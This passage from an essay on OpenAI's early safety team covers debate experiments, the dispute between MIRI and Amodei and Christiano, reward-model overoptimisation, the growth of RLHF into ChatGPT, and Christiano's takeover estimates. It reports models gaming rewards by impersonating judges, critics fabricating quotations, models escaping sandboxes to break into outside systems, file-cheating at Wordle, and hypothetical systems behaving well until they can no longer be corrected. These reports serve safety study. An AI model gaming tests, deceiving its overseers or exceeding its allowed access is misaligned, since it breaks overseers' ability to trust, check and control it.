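bits, which is 23 for a calculation of about a million steps. This is a striking result about the cost of supervision in principle, but it brings back all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. It does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and people rarely assess real arguments one bit at a time.

### Trials with AI judges

Once language models could argue in ordinary language, researchers began to test debate by having a weaker model or a person judge arguments between stronger models. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer unopposed.

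Many early trials used reading comprehension, with debaters who could read a story and a judge who could see only the passages they quoted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that debate between people worked better than consultancy in this setting, because a dishonest consultant can leave out the decisive evidence with no opponent to mention it. Judges often went wrong by ending the debate too soon. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found gains with language models as debaters, and attributed most wrong verdicts to honest debaters who chose poor quotations. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became more accurate as training made the debaters better at winning.

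These results are encouraging, but a debater who quotes from a hidden story is supplying missing information. Helping a judge who has all the information but cannot reason well enough to use it is a different problem. The advantage of debate was smaller and less consistent when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on a logic task in which its strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often found the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had failed to use it.

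In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. They scored the judge on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two.

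In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, with no measurable gain from further rounds. This fits poorly with the theory, in which extra rounds allow a judge to settle harder questions.

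Of these trials, only the one on self-play trained models to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate for its intended purpose. They trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker model, the judge, which never saw the correct answers. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to exploit the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

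When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The solver reached 74.7 percent accuracy, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because on tasks with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training. With a weaker judge, adding a rebuttal by the solver also helped, so extra rounds may help more in training than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest.

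The critic learned to object to nearly everything, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, because it earned its reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. In the 2018 game, by contrast, neither side has to take a position it disagrees with. Against the weaker judge, the critic made up quotations. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers impose restrictions like these.

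### Trials with human judges

Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read one AI debate each about a detective story and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, while the facts of the story stayed the same. The manipulative style moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

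The study was too small to show an effect for any one style. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average for ordinary rhetoric may be lower. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out, but training would still reward them for style, which should give no advantage if the central claim is right.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) separates judges' random mistakes, which should average out over many debates, from systematic ones, which would not. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about one kind of systematic mistake, a prejudice that most people share. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied this problem with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as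 mirror life. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, saw a debate or another form of argument about them, and chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate and then judged the same statement alone. Among those who questioned a single AI consultant, it did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate therefore seems able to correct some false beliefs, although the two groups started from different levels and 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The majority vote suggested in 2018, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering did not improve accuracy.

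AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. With no belief planted beforehand, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which could be due to chance, and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. This matters for the 2018 plan because people cannot judge every debate in training, so a model would have to judge most of them.

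## Does work on present-day systems carry over to systems smarter than their judges?

People at MIRI expected methods like the safety team's to fail when they were needed most. Suppose a company trains an AI system to keep its books and rewards it whenever an accountant approves them. While the system knows less than the accountant, keeping honest books is the only dependable way to win approval. Once it knows more, it can also win approval with false books that the accountant won't recognize as false. It might even keep honest books while it can tell that people are testing it, and stop once they can no longer correct it. Until then, the accountant would record the same approvals for that system as for an honest one, or for one whose false books went unnoticed.

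If this is right, good results from weak systems provide little evidence about strong ones. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure of a very capable system might leave nobody able to try again. MIRI therefore wanted to understand what goal-directed systems are before anyone built a powerful one.

Christiano disagreed with MIRI's case but described more of it to AI Impacts in 2019. One argument compares training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced minds with goals of their own. Training might likewise select for one thing and produce a system that pursues another, and the difference might show only after a radical change in the system's intelligence or situation. Another argument is that building an AI that does the right thing takes more steps than building one that merely works, and a large, chaotic organisation will probably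 get some of the extra steps wrong.

MIRI also doubted particular methods, such as adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. A model might misbehave only when it sees something that is easy to recognise but extremely hard to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Researchers could not construct that input, so they could not train the behaviour away. Christiano agreed that this problem meant adversarial training was not yet a solution. He hoped researchers could get around it by inspecting what the model's decisions depend on, or by requiring the search only to show that such an input could conceivably exist, without producing it. By his account, MIRI thought neither would work.

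### What Amodei and Christiano answered

Amodei's distrust of long, untested chains of reasoning applies to some of this, especially the analogy with evolution. It applies less to the bookkeeping problem, which assumes only that training rewards approval and that the system understands the work better than the person approving it. Christiano makes both assumptions in his own party-planning example.

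Amodei thought of safety partly as a matter of reliability. He told Wiblin that self-driving cars had been 99.9 percent safe for almost a decade but needed to be 99.999 percent safe, and that an AGI would have to meet such a standard across a much broader range of situations. He guessed there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI came closer. He still wanted the research done as a precaution, like installing a fire alarm without expecting a fire. Work on any dangers that nobody could identify in advance might have to wait until very late in the process, when, in MIRI's view, experiments become least trustworthy.

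MIRI argued that safe AI is a tiny target among all possible programs. Christiano replied that programs that do people's taxes are a tiny target too, and people write them. MIRI also drew an analogy with evolution. Christiano replied that a breeder who set out to produce an animal slightly smarter than humans, but docile and friendly, might well succeed. The breeder would not have to guarantee that the animal's distant descendants stayed friendly, because the first animal could help breed the next. MIRI's researchers thought that things would gradually go wrong over successive generations, while Christiano thought it plausible that each generation would be better than the last at preventing this. Neither side could show it was right, and Christiano said he didn't understand why their intuitions differed so much.

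He also gave less weight than MIRI did to the failure of early attempts to solve alignment. In his experience, researchers often make no headway on a problem at first and then solve it within ten years. He also saw several separate ways things could go well: the problem might not exist, ordinary effort might solve it, theory might solve it in advance, or people might decline to build dangerous systems. He still put the odds at about two to one that there was a real problem, and guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10 percent worse in expectation, though he called these numbers made up.

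### What would count as evidence

Both positions predict that weak systems will mostly behave well while people watch them, so years of such behaviour cannot settle the dispute.

The positions differ more about failures. If Amodei was right, serious failures should appear first in mild forms, in systems people can study, and remedies found there should keep helping as systems improve. Tests should also indicate fairly well how systems behave in use. If MIRI was right, remedies should remove mainly the failures that checkers can see, and more capable systems should find subtler ways to score well and get better at telling a test from real use.

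### From simulated robots to language models

The best evidence for carry-over is the later use of the 2017 preferences method. Christiano and colleagues tested it only on simulated robots and Atari games. By 2022, when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) appeared, developers had used reward models fitted to human choices to train language models to summarise texts, answer questions and act as general assistants. The basic procedure had hardly changed, except that people compared written answers instead of video clips.

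Amodei had hoped for this kind of extension. But people can often tell which of two summaries is better, so the method's success does not show that it works when they can't.

The method's main weakness carried over as well. Ibarz and colleagues had seen Atari agents exploit frozen reward models in 2018, and Gao and colleagues measured the same effect in language models. Asking people to score the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and scored the same answers with the gold model.

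They did this by RL and also by a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n* the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *R* is the improvement over the untrained policy, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from where they started. The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β gives the rate at which the proxy's errors eat into it. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole improvement has gone, and any further optimisation makes the answers worse than they were at the start. (For RL the formula has log *d* in place of the second *d*, so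 the decline is slower.) The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

This supports part of MIRI's case, since stronger optimisation eventually turned a useful reward into a harmful one. It also supports Amodei's, because the researchers could measure and predict the failure. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion weights exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their best gold score at almost the same distance.

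That last result is reassuring, but it covers only two sizes of policy, neither larger than the gold model. The gold model also could not be fooled, because its score defined a good answer, whereas a human judge can be fooled into approving false books. Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing a system smarter than its judge in their 2026 debate experiment. A model that trained alone against a weaker judge learned to deceive it, and adding a critic delayed the collapse.

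More feedback helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score anyone could reach grew roughly in line with

$$\sqrt{\log M}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40 percent. For the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but either way the returns diminish steeply. The trend also survived when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

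Aouad and colleagues supported this with a proof that, in a simplified model, no way of using *M* comparisons can do much better. The proof assumes that whoever chooses the comparisons doesn't know which answers are good. In the 2017 method, people kept judging the agent's newest behaviour as it trained, which prevented lasting exploitation in Atari. Aouad and colleagues left that kind of feedback, and tests with real human preferences, to future work. Their result is therefore a warning about collecting a large set of judgements once and optimising hard against it.

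### Cheating in the systems of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated computers during internal security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes reward hacking as a main cause. The models were looking for the answers to their test tasks instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI illustrated this with the boat race example it had published almost ten years earlier.

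The models had good reason to look for another way to succeed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the models discussed among themselves were among these. Some models already had the right answer but continued the attack for days, because they had read about the test online and believed the grader also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

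OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. Complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code, became more common during the run. Training then reinforced them, which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the tests.

These models failed in the same way as the boat, which supports Amodei's argument in one respect. Ordinary engineering also helped address the failure. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

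But researchers had known about reward hacking for ten years without eliminating it, and the cheating had grown more complex as models improved. The incident also fits what MIRI expected of organisations. An internal team had noticed some of the forbidden communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was.

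Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The incidents happened during security exercises in which the models had wrongly been told that they had no internet connection. The company's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When the investigators showed the same evidence to copies of the model without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to read it as real. Making the evidence clearer did not meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous, and then the model stopped.

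This case is a reason not to simply trust checks on models. A monitor designed to read models' reasoning would have missed the attack because, like the model, it accepted that nothing real was at stake. But other monitors would have caught it, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had hidden its actions or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. The models pursued their assigned task recklessly, which falls short of pretending to be loyal until it is safe to rebel.

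Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The drop suggests that changes in training can help, though Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It also warned that the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore doesn't show how often they would do the same in a real setting.

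Christiano raised this difficulty in a lecture that November. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. The bookkeeping system in MIRI's argument needs the same ability. This ability makes good test results less informative, though it does not show that a system is using it to hide a goal.

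Another experiment, in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), suggests that some models cheat less only because cheating gets harder. Researchers had five models play the word game *Wordle* on a computer that also held a file with the answer. They made the file harder to find over six levels and ran each model 30 times at each level. Cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two of the models cheated every time when the file was in plain view and never at the other levels. A developer who tested those two only at the harder levels would have thought them honest. More capable models might find files that these models missed, although the experiment cannot show whether these models searched and failed or did not look.

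### Does learning to cheat make a model worse in other ways?

Training that teaches a model to cheat at programming tests would be much more dangerous if it also taught the model to lie or to harm people, because developers could then create a generally untrustworthy system by accident. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether this happens with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify.

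The researchers first trained copies of the model to follow a short constitution with rules to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. They then gave the original and the copies further RL on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating. Finally, they tested the models on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The constitution did not prevent the copies from learning to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it in conversation.

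The cheating spread only a little. In simulated situations where a model acting as an agent could do harm, harmful actions became slightly more common. The most extreme misbehaviour stayed close to zero. On written tasks that didn't resemble the programming ones, the copies still cheated about half as often as the original. These results are more encouraging than MIRI's argument might suggest, but they come from one fairly small model.

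A second experiment with the same models was less reassuring. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded them for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of training, the original model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8 to 82 percent, while the copies had reached 60 percent. By 120 steps, the copies had caught up. The training had not erased the copies' rules. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. The paper's title comes from one such argument, about a homemade knife.

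A person who read that reasoning could at least see what was going wrong, but the programming experiment offered less help. On one of its two sets of test tasks, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the constitution-trained copies than by the original model, apparently because the copies cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot. Even if the copies didn't intend this, training meant to improve a model's behaviour had left its remaining bad behaviour harder to detect, as MIRI's argument predicts. However, the researchers had made the conditions deliberately artificial, with every programming task open to cheating, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary training.

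### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Christiano became much more worried during 2026. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026) he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He wrote that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, and that this had long seemed able in theory to make the agents seek power and cover their tracks. Recent incidents suggested to him that the danger was "not just a theoretical possibility".

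By November his one-year estimate seemed to have risen. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto the same month that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

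The coin flip assumes that nobody slows down, whereas the 15 percent from September allows for the chance that people do, so one does not replace the other. The two estimates for one year are easier to compare, but he had warned in September that his numbers were subjective and not stable. His 2019 figure of 10 percent instead measured how much of the future's expected value people would lose through failures of alignment, with no time limit.

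Much of the increase comes from his view of how fast AI is advancing. He told Patel that if development did not slow, the chance of superintelligence within a year was perhaps one in three. In his September statement he said that once AI systems can do all AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so. He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment.

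People who share MIRI's view can point to Christiano, a founder of the experimental approach. According to Patel's summary of the interview, he now thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also takes seriously the possibility that the crucial failure will come too quickly for trial and error.

Amodei's side can cite the same statements. Christiano changed his mind after watching real systems misbehave, as he had said in 2019 that he might. Patel also reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he mainly hopes that AI systems will work out how to align their successors, which is close to his old answer about the breeder. Even his figure of 15 percent over three years is far from the near-certain disaster that some people at MIRI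 expected, though the comparison is rough because his figure covers a short period and allows for the chance that superintelligence does not arrive within it.

An AI that acted nicely to win people's trust while planning to betray them later would probably change his mind further. He told AI Impacts that he would learn a great deal from the first such AI if it appeared despite a modest effort to prevent it. The incidents that Anthropic investigated did not go that far. An AI that kept such a plan through training and testing would be strong evidence against relying on experiments with systems that people can still check.

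It is harder to say what should reassure MIRI's side, since they expect good behaviour under observation anyway. A useful experiment would give a system problems that the researchers can check but its judge cannot, without revealing which answers the researchers will examine. If the system stayed honest as the gap in ability between it and the judge widened, in real work as well as in exercises, MIRI's prediction would look weaker. If its honesty held up to some level of ability and then collapsed, the earlier good results would have been as misleading as MIRI feared.

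## Did the team's work make AI safer or speed it up?

OpenAI used the early team's research on human feedback in its products. Critics can therefore accept that the method works and still argue that it did harm by bringing powerful AI closer before anyone knew how to control it.

### Reasons to work at a leading laboratory

OpenAI held that safety research had to be done at the forefront of AI. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that an organisation at the forefront would also be better able to build safety measures into the final system. Those measures would help only if developers adopted them, which is why Christiano wanted alignment to require little extra from them.

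Amodei said his work might speed up progress "a little bit" when asked about the worry that concern about safety might delay something very beneficial. He said he was not trying to slow AI down.

In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, Christiano argued that even if he worked full-time on speeding up AI, he would be a small part of that effort, while he was a much larger part of the alignment work that would go undone if AI came too soon. One reader replied that if people worried about AI safety were broadly right, they had probably understood something about AI's development that most of the field had missed, so a few of them might speed up AI far out of proportion to their number.

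### The case against OpenAI in 2017

A former housemate of Christiano's set out the opposing case in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). The argument considered two possibilities.

If OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, OpenAI's existence made a race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind had been well ahead and could have stopped to check its work without losing its lead. With a close competitor, each laboratory might skip safety steps for fear that the other would release something dangerous first. OpenAI also published its results, which could help others who cared less about safety.

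The writer thought it more likely that the research was not relevant. In that case, OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talented people away from organisations such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and newcomers who wanted to work on the long-term problem would find a laboratory devoted mainly to making AI more capable.

The first possibility now looks closer to the truth, since today's most capable systems grew out of the kind of research OpenAI was doing. But the essay objected to OpenAI as a whole. The writer called Christiano one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety and did not claim that his research was harmful. Critics claimed that later, after human feedback had become part of a successful product.

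### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to apply the 2017 method to language almost immediately. He writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he built a prototype that year with Alec Radford, an OpenAI language model researcher, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to work on language. The team had to build much of the software for training large language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2.

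The first results came in September 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. The model had already learned to write by predicting text, so human feedback only had to steer it. To stop it drifting into nonsense that happened to score well, they subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

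$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the text the model receives, *y* is its answer and *r* is the reward model's score. The model being trained assigns probability π to the answer, the original model assigns it probability ρ, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer loses reward if the model being trained is much more likely than the original to write it.

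After 5,000 human comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time. The model did less well at summarizing, where even after 60,000 comparisons it mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The people judging the summaries liked this, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

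A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their judges more carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights to those written by the posts' own authors 61 percent of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, which had only been trained to imitate human summaries, 43 percent of the time. Longer summaries explained part of the advantage, but not most of it.

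In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the next step, a general assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI made it from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's own. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for customers who built software on its language models, and said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

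ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

| Date | Work | System | Early team members involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Preferences paper | Simulated robots and Atari games | Amodei, Christiano, Brown |
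| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 | Amodei, Christiano, Brown, Irving, Ziegler |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Models like GPT-3, up to 6.7 billion weights | Christiano (team lead), Amodei, Ziegler |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, up to 175 billion weights | Christiano, who had since left OpenAI |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | A successor to GPT-3 | None known |

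Some of the team's earlier collaborators also worked on the last two steps. Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, had become a team leader at OpenAI and helped lead InstructGPT. Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, also worked on InstructGPT, and Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT.

The early team therefore contributed directly to every step up to InstructGPT, and ChatGPT used the method they had developed. That makes the team one cause of ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how much later a similar product would have appeared without them.

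### How much difference did human feedback make?

Christiano published his defence of the research, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, on 25 January 2023, when ChatGPT was less than two months old. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income and that imitation worked nearly as well. He also thought that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it.

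One critic, replying to the essay, was baffled by this, because RLHF seemed to be about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved significantly, and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy to try. He said the release surprised most people because they had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

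Two other OpenAI models offer a partial test. The company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning, partly on answers that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, using RL with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small conversational tests and ChatGPT clearly better. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. Because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, the comparison is better evidence about the value of RL than about the value of human feedback.

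The InstructGPT experiments support the critic's argument. Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over a baseline trained only on example answers. That is a substantial advantage on the kinds of requests customers made, although a company might still have been able to sell the weaker model.

The critic also mentioned the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would suggest that imitation was not good enough for a public product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Neither had inside information, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

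### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano argued that Schulman would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in RL and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

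The critic wanted to see a laboratory without ties to Christiano's circle develop RLHF. Anthropic didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind isn't independent either, because its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving had moved there.

Academic research provides better evidence that others would have done similar work anyway. Ziegler and colleagues noted that a separate group led by Böhm was also training a summarising model in 2019, using a reward function learned from human ratings. Böhm's project was much smaller, with ratings of about 2,500 summaries. Other researchers had already used human feedback to train systems for translation and dialogue. The method was clearly going to spread, but OpenAI's team was unusual in using tens of thousands of human judgements to train large language models.

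Another commenter on Christiano's essay argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters even if someone else would eventually have done it. He was right that the commenter's argument leaves this out, but his answer also applies to the harm, because if RLHF arrived a year early, the products it made possible did too.

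### Days, weeks or months

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten.

Christiano and the critic also tried to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release. The critic thought it had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, out of a 2023 total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, but accepted it once he understood how broadly the critic was defining investment. He estimated that the release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF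 responsible for a month or two.

These are rough guesses by two people who had no way to test them, but even the critic's own estimate is less than four months. The critic was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race, particularly Google and Microsoft, which the critic considered less careful than the leading AI laboratories. More competitors could also make AI harder to regulate. The harm from added competition is close to what the 2017 essay had predicted, and an estimate in weeks doesn't measure it.

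Christiano also questioned whether slowing down would have helped. He argued that if companies had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress might have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He expected most useful safety research to happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so an early delay would gain little. One reader objected that it would be better still if people then chose not to rush forward. Christiano's argument is reasonable if nobody can arrange such a pause, but he gives little weight to the time governments might need to prepare.

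He thought the main argument that safety researchers had done harm was their part in training language models, not RLHF. That argument applies to Amodei more than to anyone else on the early team. When Amodei left, OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction alongside Sutskever. Brown, who had worked on the preferences paper, was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Amodei's prediction of a minor effect may have been right about the safety team's 2017 experiments, but it is much harder to defend for his later work.

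### What the research did for safety

InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 by several measures. On tasks that called for using only information in the request, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When the request asked for respectful language, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. But it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. It also usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to misuse.

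The method also needed little computation. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as having a low "alignment tax", meaning that developers lose little by aligning their models this way. Christiano had asked for such a method in 2015. Ouyang and colleagues also concluded that, for their customers, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. Critics who worry that the work sped up AI see that conclusion as part of the problem.

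Christiano had meant RLHF as a first step towards harder problems. Debate and recursive reward modelling, for example, need a model trained on expensive human judgements. Some critics feared that RLHF would hide the problems, because it teaches models to choose behaviour that looks fine, even when that behaviour is harmful. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, or have a weak judge train a model and a stronger judge check the results.

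The argument against his work that he found most compelling was that it came too early. He had expected debate and methods for splitting up questions to start giving interesting results with a fairly small version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models. His early start therefore helped safety less than he had hoped, regardless of how it affected the pace of AI.

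### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

The team's supporters also hoped that safety-minded people could influence OpenAI from the inside. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

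OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, so OpenAI did not have to spend any of the grant on the safety team. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

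The sum was large for the field. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) describes a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much. The OpenAI grant equalled about 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had committed. Hoffman (2017) criticised the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. One commenter on that post wrote that it would be a very pleasant surprise if the money had rescued a good safety programme that OpenAI had trouble funding, but that the published reasons for the grant would then be badly misleading.

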